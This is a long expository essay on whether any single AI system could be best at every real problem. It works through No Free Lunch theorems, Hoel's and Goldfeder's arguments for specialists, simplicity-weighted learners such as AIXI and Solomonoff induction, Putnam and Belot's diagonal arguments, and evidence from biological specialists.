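The neuroscientist Erik Hoel turned Kelly's rule into an argument from evolution in a July 2017 essay, which he later updated for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel contrasts two views of intelligence. In one, intelligence is like a dial that someone could turn up from a mouse to Einstein and then to near-omniscience. In the other, which he prefers, each intelligence is adapted to a small part of the space of possible problems, much as each species is adapted to its habitat.

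Hoel cites Wolpert and Macready's theorem in support but does not rely on it. He concedes that it covers all possible problems, without weighting them by how likely they are to exist. Instead he proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle" that would apply to evolution, intelligence, learning and engineering. The theorem is one concrete example of this principle, so Hoel has to support the rest in some other way.

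Hoel imagines a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than the fittest species now living there. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal famous for its hardiness), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but Hoel says nobody could build it, even if we include only the environments likely to occur on Earth. That restriction makes the example directly relevant to the optimists' case.

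Hoel explains the impossibility by analogy with evolution. A mutation that makes an organism fitter in its present environment will often, and perhaps always, make it less fit in others. Since environments keep changing, no species ever reaches a final, perfect form. He expects the principle to apply more strongly where environments vary more and change faster. Similarly, a change to a brain or a neural network that helps with one set of problems will make it worse at others. He argues that no single network could play perfect Go, pick out two matching pixels on a noisy television screen, move with agility, tell a funny story, bluff at poker and factor huge numbers quickly.

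Some items on that list are stricter than the question requires. A system could be the best at Go without playing it perfectly. Hoel's superorganism is a better test because it must outdo real rivals, but even there he requires a strict win when a tie would be enough.

The harder problem is that Hoel's principle needs at least some of the losses to fall on real problems, while under the theorem they can all fall on noise that nobody will ever need to predict. The human brain suggests that losses on real problems can be small. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, notes that the human brain works much better than other primates' brains in an extremely broad range of environments, including many for which natural selection never prepared it. People have even been able to think clearly on the Moon.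 This doesn't prove that the larger brain had no drawbacks, but it counts against the stronger claim that every gain in one environment brings a comparable loss in another.

### Bodies and software

The superorganism example is convincing largely because its requirements are physically incompatible. An orca's strength depends on a large body, which takes years to grow, while a bacterium can divide quickly because it is tiny. No organism can be both sizes. It is much less clear that being good at Go conflicts with being able to tell a joke.

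Readers raised this objection in the comments on Hoel's essay. One pointed out that software is more flexible than hardware, so an AI could temporarily reorganise itself to suit the task. Hoel compared this to claiming to have made a universal tool by strapping a corkscrew to a sledgehammer and then adding every other tool in turn. The result is obviously worse than the separate tools, and he doubted that the method would work any better in software.

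The reader replied that strapping tools together fails because each one adds weight and cost, but a computer can play chess without any circuits designed for chess. It needs only a program, which a general AI could write when it learned the rules. The reader compared this to a key-copying machine, which can make a huge number of different keys without a separate device for each.

A generalist AI can keep many specialist programs with little burden, because a program that isn't running uses storage but almost no energy or computing time. A thousand unused programs burden a computer much less than a thousand unused tools attached to it would burden a sledgehammer. But the generalist needs time to recognise that a task calls for a chess program and to write one, while a specialist that already has the program does not. If the score depends on speed or total computation, the generalist may lose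 by a small margin. If it depends only on the quality of play after both have had ample time to prepare, the two may tie.

Another of Hoel's reasons for expecting no final winner is that an organism's fitness depends partly on what other organisms do. He suggests that intelligence involves similar feedback. This seems right for poker or stock trading, where a strategy that works today may fail once rivals adapt to it. It doesn't apply to factoring a number, because the number stays the same whatever anyone else does. Many real problems are fixed in this way, and the sceptics need a different argument for those.

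### Would specialists drive out an adequate generalist?

Hoel also argues that a merely adequate general intelligence would lose out to specialists that had given up some abilities to maximise others. In 2017 he thought this was already happening, because narrow neural networks were taking over work from people, who are generalists.

Hoel also gave two pieces of evidence from AI. Networks trained on one task were notoriously hard to adapt to another, and a study of simple game-playing programs found none that did well on the full selection of games. But in his update he concedes that individual agents can now do very well on multiple tasks without the switching between modules that he had described. He now expects to see general AI equivalent to a human in his lifetime, but he still stands by his principle and thinks that true superintelligence is impossible.

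The concession weakens his evidence more than his conclusion. If one network can learn many tasks well, this used to be hard partly because of the methods of the time. But an agent that does very well on many tasks may still do worse than a specialist on each of them.

But a generalist that is only slightly worse than the specialists may not lose much business. Someone has to design, train and maintain every specialist, and for many tasks a slightly better result won't repay the expense. Hoel's prediction about competition therefore holds only if the specialists' advantage is large enough to justify that expense. Which system is best is a separate question, because a specialist could still be the best at its task even if nobody thinks it is worth building.

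### Dividing a limited budget

Goldfeder and colleagues make the sceptical case in more technical terms. They argue that AI research should drop generality as its goal and aim for systems that adapt quickly to important tasks and then specialise in them.

The argument that more tasks leave less energy for each is a good objection to definitions of general intelligence that cover every computable problem. It applies less to the problems on Earth, which are numerous but finite.

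The specialist's advantage also depends heavily on how much the tasks overlap. Suppose a generalist has a training budget of 1,000 units and must learn 100 tasks. If the tasks have nothing in common, each gets 10 units, while a specialist with the same budget can put all 1,000 into its one task. Now suppose the generalist puts 900 units into knowledge that helps with every task, such as language and basic physics, and divides the other 100 equally. Each task then benefits from 901 units, so the specialist's advantage falls from 990 units to 99.

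Whether those 99 units affect the result depends on the task. In noughts and crosses they would change nothing, because both systems would easily learn to play perfectly. In a task where more training always helps a little, the specialist would stay ahead. So the argument is sound only where extra resources still improve the score and the generalist has used some of its own on things that don't help.

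Overlap can eliminate the specialist's advantage, but a generalist can at most tie with the best possible specialist on each task. Anyone who wanted to do well at a single task could copy the generalist and use the copy for that task alone. If some change would improve the copy's score on that task, they could make it, even if it ruined the copy's other abilities.

Which resource is limited also matters. A system that does one task at a time can devote all its running time and energy to that task, however many others it has learned. Training and memory have to be divided among tasks, so whatever a system uses to learn chess is unavailable for chemistry. Learning more tasks increases the time and energy needed to run each one only if the added knowledge makes the system bigger and it has to use all of itself every time.

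According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepted that the theorem constrains finite systems and said they must specialise to some degree around their "target distribution", the range of problems they are learning to handle. But that range could include every problem that people care about, so a system can be specialised for the real world, as opposed to noise, without being specialised for a single task such as chess.

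### When tasks interfere in training

A second difficulty is that learning one task can make a system worse at another, which Goldfeder and colleagues call "negative transfer". This happens when tasks have to share a network's limited capacity, or when training on them pushes its parameters in opposite directions. They accept that training on several tasks can improve results when the tasks share an underlying structure.

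A network with a single parameter, w, is enough to illustrate both effects. Let its error on task A be (w − 1)² and its error on task B be (w + 1)². A specialist in A sets w to 1 and makes no error, and a specialist in B does the same with w at −1. A system that must use one value for both tasks has a total error of

(w − 1)² + (w + 1)² = 2w² + 2,

which is smallest when w is 0. It then has an error of 1 on each task and loses to both specialists. It could match the specialist in A by setting w to 1, but its error on B would rise to 4.

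The conflict disappears if the system can identify which task it faces and store a separate value for each. It then needs two parameters instead of one, but has no error on either task. The conflict also disappears if both tasks need the same value, in which case one parameter is enough. Interference therefore makes a generalist worse only when its tasks conflict and it lacks the capacity or the information to keep them separate. How often this happens in large models has to be measured.

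### Planning in the worst case

The third technical argument is about planning. Goldfeder and colleagues say that much of what people mean by an AI that can "do anything" consists of planning and making decisions under uncertainty. They cite proofs that general planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case, meaning that the hardest examples require an infeasible amount of computation.

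STRIPS, a standard way of describing planning problems to a computer, illustrates the difficulty. It represents the world as a list of facts, each true or false, such as whether a parcel is in the van. Each action has conditions that must hold before it can happen, and it changes some of the facts. The planner looks for a series of actions that leads to the goal. With 30 facts there are 2³⁰ possible states, more than a billion, and every further fact doubles the number. A specialist can avoid much of this search if its problems are all of an easier kind. For example, a railway planner can use the fact that trains stay on tracks.

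Goldfeder and colleagues claim that there is no reason to expect planning to be computationally easy across arbitrary environments, not that it is impossible in practice. They are right, but this doesn't show that specialists will win. A planning problem that is intractable for every algorithm is intractable for specialists too. On easier problems, a generalist could store the same shortcuts as the specialists and check which one applies. If that check is quick, the generalist loses very little. Specialists have a serious advantage only if the useful structure is hard to recognise and their designers have specified in advance what to look for.

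### Folding proteins and folding laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues apply these arguments to a system that must both fold laundry and predict the three-dimensional shapes of protein molecules, a problem known as protein folding. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold made dramatic progress on protein folding, which Goldfeder and colleagues attribute to training and design choices specific to the task. They expect the combined system to do worse at it than a specialist, "unless it internally recovers specialization". It might do that by sending different tasks to different parts of itself, or by containing a separate model for each task.

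This exception makes the prediction hard to test. If a general model matched the best specialist at proteins, someone could always say that the model must have specialised internally, so the result would not refute the prediction. To test it, researchers would need to measure internal specialisation separately from the model's score. They could, for example, switch off the parts of the network that are most active on proteins and see whether the model gets worse at folding laundry.

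By allowing this exception, the sceptics may also give up their main point. Some large language models already contain a router, which sends each piece of text to a few of the many groups of parameters in the network. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this as evidence that specialisation wins, because such models get their breadth from specialised parts. An optimist could reply that the result is still one system. Goldfeder and colleagues also observe that the brain is "a system of systems", and infer that no single system will adapt as humans do. But we still count a person as one individual, even though the brain has specialised regions. If specialised parts are allowed, the sceptics no longer deny that a best system could exist, and are only making a claim about how it would have to be built.

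A specialist can still have an advantage when the memory budget is limited. If a generalist has room for 100 million parameters and half of them are useful only for laundry, it has 50 million left for protein folding, while a specialist of the same size can use all 100 million. Routing saves computation by leaving the laundry half idle while the system works on proteins, but those parameters still take up memory. The generalist would therefore lose at protein folding as long as extra parameters improved the score. With a larger budget, that improvement might become too small to detect.

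Goldfeder and colleagues also compare AI with markets, where firms that perform too poorly go out of business. They expect users to ignore models that are too costly, too unreliable or not accurate enough in the areas that matter. That is plausible, but it applies to specialists as much as generalists. Users may prefer one reliable model to a dozen slightly better ones that they have to buy and learn separately.

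They also object that AI would stop evolving once somebody found a single winning design. Hoel similarly says that superintelligence would be an end to evolution, and that evolution never stops. Neither remark is strong evidence. Progress on a particular problem can end, as it has for noughts and crosses, and the dispute is about whether it could end for all real problems together.

### Better than people without being best

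Kelly and Hoel draw the broader conclusion from trade-offs that fears of superhuman AI are exaggerated. The blogger Kaura answers them both in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura agrees with Kelly that nothing can optimise everything, but denies that this would stop an AI from being vastly better than people at the abilities that give it power over the world. A reader of Hoel's essay similarly argued that there may be no optimal intelligence, only a large class of comparable ones with different strengths, and that the whole class may still be far more intelligent than we are.

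Suppose that on every task the best people score 60 per cent, a generalist AI scores 95 and a specialist AI scores 96. The generalist beats the best people by 35 points on every task, but it is not the best system at any of them.

Kaura gives several reasons to think people are far from the limit. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a larger brain would need more energy. Smaller neurons can be packed more closely, which seems to help with complex information, but ours are already near the size where they would start to misfire at random. Evolution also selected people for getting along in groups and having children, not for large-scale engineering. An artificial system could give up many of the abilities a body needs and use the resources elsewhere. It might also switch between ways of thinking more freely than we can, so some of its trade-offs would be temporary.

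Kaura also disputes an idea attributed to Hoel, that mental abilities are like sliders, most of them linked so that raising one lowers another. Among most people, those who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. That is fair evidence against strong trade-offs within the normal human range, but weaker evidence about the best possible systems, because abilities can rise together among ordinary performers and still conflict among the very best. In the comments on the 2014 forum post, readers compared intelligence with sport. One said that a very overweight person would do badly at tennis, sprinting and football alike, so there is something like general sporting ability. Another pointed out that Olympic athletes have a wide range of body types, because at that level each sport rewards a different build.

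If Kaura is right, Kelly and Hoel's trade-offs offer little reassurance about the dangers of AI. As Princeton CITP puts it, a superintelligence "only needs to outperform us". Replying to a reader, Hoel accepted that machines could be superhuman in the way Einstein was compared with most people, but said he was denying something much closer to omniscience.

None of this settles whether one system could be best at every real problem, because Kaura compares AI with people, not with the best specialist machines. Kaura doesn't claim that any one system would match all those machines, and the essay's opening concession suggests that none would.

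Kaura's account of the future still includes specialists. Hoel hoped that narrow systems could outcompete a powerful generalist. Kaura replies that a generalist would eventually be better than people at creating narrow systems and combining their results. The generalist might then control the specialists, but it would have a reason to use them, presumably because they did some jobs better or with fewer resources than it could alone.

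The same is true of Kaura's answer to the superorganism. Kaura says human civilisation is a reasonable approximation of one. People can live almost anywhere interesting on Earth, and they can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to, which tardigrades can't do to people. But this is a different kind of success from the one Hoel described. Tardigrades may survive extinction events that people would not, and bacteria still multiply faster. Civilisation also gets its power from doctors, engineers, ships and drills, each of which does a few things well.

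## Does restricting the problems produce a single winner?

The optimists and the sceptics agree that an AI will face only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Whether one algorithm is best on all of those depends on which problems they are. In some restricted classes, all algorithms still tie. In others, one algorithm is best on every problem. There are also classes where the algorithms differ, but each does worse than some other algorithm on at least one problem.

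### When algorithms still tie

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition for a tie in 2001. If every function in a finite class has the same weight, algorithms that never revisit a point have the same average performance, on every possible score, exactly when the class is closed under permutation. A class is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among the points always produces a function in the class. With three boxes, the class 001, 010, 100 is closed under permutation, because moving the 1 to another box always gives a function in the class. The class 001, 010 is not, because moving the 1 to the first box gives 100, which is missing.

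Jansen (2012) gives a short proof in the lecture slides *Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics*. Suppose one algorithm opens the boxes in the order A, B, C and another in the order C, B, A. On the function 011, the first algorithm reads 0, 1, 1. Swapping the contents of A and C gives 110, on which the second algorithm also reads 0, 1, 1. A suitable shuffle exists for any function and any two algorithms, even algorithms that adapt to the values they read. We can build it step by step by pairing the boxes that the two algorithms open next after reading the same values. If the class is closed, it contains the shuffled function. Both algorithms therefore produce exactly the same sequences of values over the class, and any score based on those values has the same average.

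In the other direction, suppose a class contains 001 but not 100. Searching in the order A, B, C produces the sequence 0, 0, 1 on the function 001. Searching in the order C, B, A would produce that sequence only on 100, which is not in the class. If a score awards one point for 0, 0, 1 and nothing for any other sequence, the first order earns a point on 001 and the second never earns any.

Nobody would use such a score in practice, and the theorem guarantees only that some score separates some pair of algorithms. For example, the class 110, 001 is not closed. If a searcher has only one look, every box is equally good, because each contains a 1 in exactly one of the two functions. With two looks the choice matters, because opening A and C always reveals a 1, while opening A and B misses it on 001. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) points out that knowing the condition is broken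 doesn't tell us how much algorithms differ. If the differences are small, a better algorithm may be very hard to find.

Igel and Toussaint extended the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. All algorithms tie if and only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other are equally likely. So a tie requires 001, 010 and 100 to have the same probability, but 111 may have a different one.

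A combination lock with 10,000 codes meets this condition if its owner chose the code at random and the lock gives no hints. Each possible code corresponds to a function that equals 1 at that code and 0 at every other, and all 10,000 functions are shuffles of one another. For N points of which n are solutions, Igel and Toussaint give the average number of attempts as (N + 1)/(n + 1), so every order of trying the codes takes 5,000.5 attempts on average. If the owner is more likely to choose a birthday or 1234, a thief who tries those first will need fewer attempts on average. Some real problems therefore satisfy the theorem's condition, but only when nobody has any useful information about the answer.

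### How rare are closed classes?

Igel and Toussaint counted the closed classes in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. A closed class that contains a function must also contain all its shuffles, so it includes or omits each group of shuffles as a whole. Three boxes give four groups: 000 alone, the three functions with a single 1, the three with two 1s, and 111 alone. That makes 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed classes, out of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty classes that the eight functions can form. The same calculation for larger numbers of boxes gives these results.

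| Boxes | Groups | Closed classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 255 |
| 4 | 5 | 31 | 65,535 |
| 8 | 9 | 511 | about 10⁷⁷ |

Igel and Toussaint conclude that algorithms will almost certainly not all tie on a restricted class of functions, provided that the class "is chosen uniformly". The class of problems on Earth was not drawn at random from all possible classes, so their conclusion may not apply to it.

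The count also includes escapes that make almost no difference. With 20 boxes there are more than a million functions. Removing one, such as the function whose only 1 is in the last box, leaves a class that is not closed, but changes any searcher's average number of looks by less than 0.00002.

Igel and Toussaint make the better argument that real problems usually involve some idea of neighbouring points. Suppose that temperatures in neighbouring towns along a road never differ by more than 2 degrees, but the warmest and coldest towns can differ by 10. Shuffling the temperatures can put the coldest town next to the warmest, which breaks the rule, so the class of possible temperature patterns isn't closed under shuffling. The same holds for any class that limits the difference between neighbours to less than the full range of values.

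A limit on the number of local minima, points that are lower than all their neighbours, can have the same effect. For example, one function gives 1 when a string of binary digits contains an even number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Changing any digit changes the result, so half of all the strings are local minima. If functions this jagged can be ruled out, the remaining class is not closed. According to *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026), Maurice Clerc has also proved that the tie fails for certain classes of continuous functions.

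Real search programs often revisit points, and Marshall and Hinton show that this also breaks the tie. A program that opens box A twice is effectively searching four boxes, one of which is a copy of A. Functions in which A and its copy differ never occur, so the enlarged class isn't closed. Marshall and Hinton prove that, on any set of problems, a randomly chosen order without repeats can be expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen method with needless repeats. This is a good reason to avoid needless repeats, but it doesn't favor any one order without repeats over another.

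The evidence that real problem classes are seldom closed is therefore strong, and it comes more from their structure than from the count. Igel and Toussaint draw a modest conclusion from it, writing that breaking the condition allows a "Free Appetizer" but doesn't produce a free lunch.

### A class with a winner and a class without one

In the class 000, 001, 011, 111, the values never fall from left to right. The digits could describe three ropes of increasing thickness, with a 1 for each rope that can hold a certain load. If the goal is to find any rope that holds, testing the thickest, C, first takes one test on 001, 011 and 111. On 000 there is no such rope to find, so no other plan can do better on any of the four functions.

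No plan is best on all four functions if the searcher instead wants to find the thinnest rope that holds, or to learn that none does. Testing B first always takes two looks, which is the best possible average when the four functions are equally likely. But testing A first takes only one look on 111, and testing C first takes only one on 000. Whether a class has a single winner therefore depends on the goal as well as on the problems in the class.

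Now take the class containing 001 and 100, with the original goal of finding a 1. The algorithms differ here, because opening B first wastes a look on a box that is always empty. Opening A first takes one look on 100 and two on 001, while opening C first does the reverse. Each of these two plans is slower than the other on one function, so no algorithm is best on both.

As in the earlier box example, weighting the functions can produce a winner on average, but not one that is best on both. Opening C first does worse than opening A first on 100, however rarely 100 occurs. A searcher who tosses a coin to decide whether to open A or C first needs an average of 1.5 looks on each function, which is more than the specialist for that function needs.

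For any finite class of functions with fixed weights and a fixed score, some plan must have the best average. Toussaint's lecture slides for the Technical University of Berlin (2024) describe how to find that plan in principle. The searcher starts with a probability for each function, updates the probabilities after each look and plans every later look in advance. This calculation is intractable for problems of realistic size. So a best plan exists whether or not real problems have special structure, but finding a usable algorithm that comes close to it depends on finding such structure.

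Being best on every problem is much harder. For any function that contains a 1, some searcher finds a 1 in the first box it opens. A single winner has to match all those searchers, so the first box it opens must contain a 1 in every function that has one. The third box meets this condition in the class 000, 001, 011, 111, but no box does in the class 001, 100.

### What counts as one problem?

That condition is severe partly because it treats every function as a separate problem. A thief who happens to try 7294 first beats everyone at opening a lock with that code, but that doesn't make the thief an expert on locks. Jansen observes that if a class contains only one function, some algorithm solves it in one look, and he calls this result pointless.

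Jansen avoids the difficulty by grouping each function with the versions of it made by switching 0s and 1s at certain positions in the input. A function that outputs 1 for only one string of 20 binary digits then belongs to a group of 2²⁰ functions, one for each string that could produce the 1. Knowing the answer for one of them no longer helps much. The best average that any algorithm can guarantee for every function in the group is 524,288.5 looks, which searching in random order achieves.

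The same choice comes up with AI. Chess is a huge collection of positions and opponents rather than a single function, and protein folding is a collection of proteins. A fair specialist is built for the whole task, rather than having memorised the answer to a single test question. Grouping more problems together makes a winner easier to find. If 001 and 100 count as one task with equal weights, opening A first and opening C first both average 1.5 looks, and both are best. If all the problems on Earth counted as one task, the system with the best average would be best at it by definition. The question is interesting only at the level of tasks such as chess or protein folding, where a specialist can know something useful without knowing the answers.

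Such knowledge can greatly reduce the number of looks needed. In one of Jansen's examples, each function depends on a list of binary variables, and its value is a constant plus a weight for each variable that is 1 and for each pair that are both 1. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, but a specialist built with knowledge of this form can work out all the weights by looking at every input with zero, one or two variables set to 1. It can then calculate the best input without looking at any others, and use one more look to check it. The total is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 1 = 5,052 looks.

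However, the calculation in the middle is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all such functions. This specialist is extremely good if only looks count, but it may be useless if computing time also counts, and a searcher who settles for a rough answer could do better. Identifying a winner therefore requires fixing the resource budget as well as restricting the problems.

### Free lunches for simple problems

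The optimists' main mathematical proposal is to weight problems by simplicity rather than exclude any. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) tried this for classification in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. They gave each possible labelling a high weight if a short program can produce it. They call this a universal bias because it favours structured problems over random ones without favouring any particular kind of structure.

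They then prove that some algorithm does better than guessing on average. Suppose there are 2ⁿ cases with yes-or-no labels, and the algorithm sees all but three of them. If every label it has seen is a yes, it answers yes for the other three. Eight labellings fit what it has seen. The labelling with only yeses is very simple, so its weight stays above some fixed amount however many cases there are. Each of the other seven has at least one no, and their weights shrink towards zero as n grows. For large enough n, answering yes therefore gives an expected error below one half. In all other situations, the algorithm can keep its expected error at or below one half by answering all yes or all no, whichever has the lower expected error.

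This is a free lunch, but possibly a small one. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak". It also requires almost every label to be known in advance.

A second algorithm of theirs does much better. It chooses the simplest labelling that fits the known labels and uses it to predict the rest. When the cases are themselves simple to describe and a small, randomly chosen fraction θ of the n labels is known, the share of errors on the others is at most roughly

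2K / (n × θ),

where K is the complexity of the true labelling given the cases. For example, take a million cases, a tenth of them labelled, and a rule that needs 1,000 bits. The algorithm gets at most about 2 per cent of the remaining cases wrong, leaving some small constants aside. The guarantee covers every kind of simple rule, which is close to what the optimists hope for.

The general learner's success depends on good training data, however. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the 16 strings of four binary digits, each labelled with its own first digit. Suppose the general learner is trained only on the eight strings that begin with 0. All their labels are 0, so the simplest rule is probably "always 0", which is wrong on all eight of the other strings. A specialist built to copy the first digit would get every one right, because its design includes the information missing from the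 general learner's data.

The bigger drawback is that no computer can run this algorithm, for the same reason that none can run AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter suggest using ordinary compression programs as a substitute, and there are computable methods such as Levin search, which divides running time among all possible programs and gives shorter ones more. But the ideal algorithm's guarantee doesn't necessarily hold for a substitute.

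For predicting sequences, the corresponding ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest that it arguably solves the problem of defining optimal inductive reasoning. If a 500-bit program generates an endless sequence of binary digits, Solomonoff induction makes at most some multiple of 500 mistakes, even though it starts with no knowledge of the subject. But a specialist that already contains the program makes no mistakes.

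Simplicity weights can support the claim that one system is best on average, but not the claim that it is best on every problem. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, a paper from the theory's own literature about agents that weigh many possible environments, notes that a policy based on a more accurate estimate of the actual environment will outperform the general agent in that environment, though it will probably do worse in others.

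### Simple problems on which a good method fails

Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2001), in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics*, gave a way to construct simple problems that defeat any given black-box search method, even though they resemble problems the method handles well. They called this result the "almost no free lunch" theorem.

Suppose such a method works well on a function f whose inputs are strings of 60 binary digits, and consider its first 2²⁰ looks, about a million. Grouping the inputs by their first 40 digits gives 2⁴⁰ blocks, about a trillion, with about a million inputs in each. That is an average of about one look per million blocks, so there is at least one block that the method has less than a one-in-a-million chance of visiting. If we change f by giving one input in that block a value higher than any other, the method will almost certainly behave exactly as it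 did before and miss the new maximum.

For inputs of n digits, Jansen's slides give a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−n/3) that the method misses the maximum in its first 2^(n/3) looks. If f can take N different values, there are at least N^(2^(n/3) − 1) functions like this, because the other values in the neglected block can be almost anything. Exponentially many of them are nearly as simple as f, because a program for one needs only the program for f and an instruction to return a higher value at one particular input. In the example, that input is 60 digits long.

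How much those 60 digits matter depends on how simplicity is used. They add little to a program that is already thousands of bits long. But Legg and Hutter's measure halves a problem's weight with each extra bit, so 60 extra bits divide the weight by about 10¹⁸. The altered functions could therefore have almost no effect on which method is best on average, but a method must still be best on them to be best on every problem.

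A rival beats the method on an altered function only if it looks in the right block, and nothing in the rest of the function shows where that is. Droste and colleagues conclude that search methods work only on functions that contain the right hints for them. Functions like the altered ones may well exist in practice. For example, a programmer could hide a back door that responds to one exact input in otherwise ordinary software. The programmer could find it immediately by testing that input, while a general search might never find it. But this advantage comes from knowing the input rather than from being better at searching software. It disappears if the task is to find back doors in general, because the hidden input could be anywhere.

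### Any computable predictor has a sequence that defeats it

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computer program could succeed on every computable sequence, so any method that does, not just Solomonoff induction, must be uncomputable. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) quotes the argument and extends it to several other kinds of prediction.

For any program that guesses each digit of a binary sequence before reading it, there is a computable sequence on which every guess is wrong. The first digit is the opposite of the program's first guess, and each later digit is the opposite of what the program guesses after reading all the earlier ones. Because this procedure generates the sequence, another program can use it to predict every digit correctly.

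Suppose the predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The procedure produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is easy for a predictor that expects digits to alternate.

A system can combine the two predictors by starting with the repeating rule and switching rules after every mistake. It makes two mistakes on an endless run of 1s and one on the alternating sequence, then makes no more on either. Belot shows that, in general, switching like this produces a predictor that eventually succeeds wherever the original did, and also on any further list of sequences that a single program can generate. But some sequence still defeats each improved predictor, so it can be improved again, and no predictor is best. For example, the sequence 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on defeats the system just described.

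Belot proves that this remains true even if a predictor may keep making mistakes forever, as long as the share of its guesses that are wrong shrinks to zero. Every predictor also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite guess and so succeeds only where the original fails. In a precise technical sense, each program fails on far more computable sequences than it succeeds on. These results don't depend on how probable each problem is, so choosing more realistic probabilities doesn't avoid them. But they concern the class of all computable sequences, most of which nobody will ever need to predict.

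Restricting that class can make success possible. Belot cites a result by Bārzdiņš implying that one program can learn every sequence a computer can generate within a fixed time limit. The predictor lists every program, stops any that exceeds the limit, and predicts with the first one that fits the data so far. Each wrong program is dropped when it makes a mistake, so the predictor eventually reaches a right one. If every natural process people want to predict can be computed within some such limit, a single machine could in principle learn them all.

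This may be the strongest result in the optimists' favour, because it covers every sequence in the class and not just the average. But "eventually" could be a very long time, since a program 100 bits long could have around 10³⁰ others ahead of it on the list, while a specialist could start with the right one. The general predictor must also use more computing time than the sequences in its class require, because otherwise the sequence that defeats it would belong to the class.

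It seems that somebody could build a defeating sequence on Earth, though this is an inference from the proof and not part of it. Anyone who has a copy of an AI, and can afford to run it, can ask it to predict a digit and then write down the opposite. Repeating this 1,000 times would produce 1,000 digits, and the AI would get every one wrong. A rival that stores those digits would get them all right, using far less memory than any modern AI. The procedure also works on a system made of many specialists, provided that someone can run the whole system.

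The result is weaker if the AI guesses partly at random and keeps its random numbers private. An opponent can then only write down the digit the AI is less likely to guess each time, which limits the AI to at most half marks on average. The AI's owner could also store the 1,000 digits in the next version, which would then get them right, but the same procedure would produce a new sequence to defeat it. As with the lock, a rival that has memorised one answer is a specialist that takes very little work to build.

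So nobody should expect a computable system to be best at every problem that someone on Earth could pose. In practice, versions of Putnam's argument are most likely to appear in problems set by opponents, where Hoel's point about feedback applies. A fraudster, for example, may test messages on a copy of a spam filter until one gets through.

### Agents that act

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied systems that act rather than only predict, and their result is even less encouraging for anyone who wants a single winner. It concerns Pareto optimality, a much weaker standard than being best on every problem. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved earlier that the ideal agent AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter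 proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so the standard cannot single out a winner.

If a policy involves no chance and sometimes presses the right button, then however clever it is, always pressing the left button does better in some environment. That environment leads both policies to the first situation where they differ, then gives full reward forever to any agent that presses left there and nothing to any agent that presses right. A short program could specify this environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to policies that choose at random.

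No policy is therefore best on every problem in this class, because any two policies that behave differently can each beat the other on some problem. The environments in the proof are contrived, because they reward one arbitrary action and punish all others permanently. People build milder versions, such as a machine that locks for good after one wrong password. Most real environments allow an agent to recover from a mistake, and this particular proof would no longer work if the class excluded those that don't.

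AIXI can be called best on average if the weights favour simplicity, but Leike and Hutter show that this depends heavily on the reference machine used to measure program length. They construct a machine that gives a very high weight to an environment in which any departure from some chosen policy brings zero reward for ever. An AIXI that uses these weights follows the chosen policy, however foolish, as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. If AIXI keeps its original machine and they change only the one used in Legg and Hutter's measure, they can bring AIXI's score as close as they like to the lowest possible, and can also bring the score of any computable policy as close as they like to the highest.

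Leike and Hutter can even recreate the tie for an agent with a fixed lifetime. They describe a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with random digits before the environment receives them, so all policies have the same expected reward. They admit that this machine is unnatural, since even its shortest program has to be longer than the agent's lifetime. Someone could reasonably reject such machines, but would need a principled definition of a natural machine, and they report that attempts to find one have not succeeded.

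Prediction is less sensitive to this choice. Changing the reference machine changes the number of mistakes that Solomonoff induction makes by at most a constant, because a predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its initial weights lead it to expect harm from pressing the right button, it may never find out that the button is harmless. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can reduce the problem, but an agent gives up some reward when it explores, and a specialist that already knows which buttons are safe doesn't have to.

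## What living things show about trade-offs

Hoel's superorganism is imaginary, but biologists have measured what real organisms lose by living in several environments instead of one. It would support the sceptics if every generalist did worse than the local specialists, but even a few exceptions would show that breadth doesn't always reduce performance.

In biology, a specialist depends on a narrow range of foods, hosts or conditions, but whether a species counts as one depends on which species it is compared with. *Revisiting the evolution of ecological specialization, with emphasis on insect–plant interactions* (Forister, Dyer and colleagues, 2012) describes the Colorado potato beetle as a generalist compared with its close relatives. The beetle attacks at least 20 species of plant, while researchers have recorded each of those relatives on only one or two. The paper adds that an animal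 can be specialized in one respect, such as diet, and general in another, such as the temperatures it tolerates.

### Why ecologists expect specialists

Generalists, organisms that can use many foods or hosts, haven't replaced specialists, even though nearly every natural environment is varied and their flexibility would seem to be an advantage. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) traces this puzzle to models that Levins published in 1968. The usual answer is that generalists do somewhat worse in each environment they use than a specialist would.

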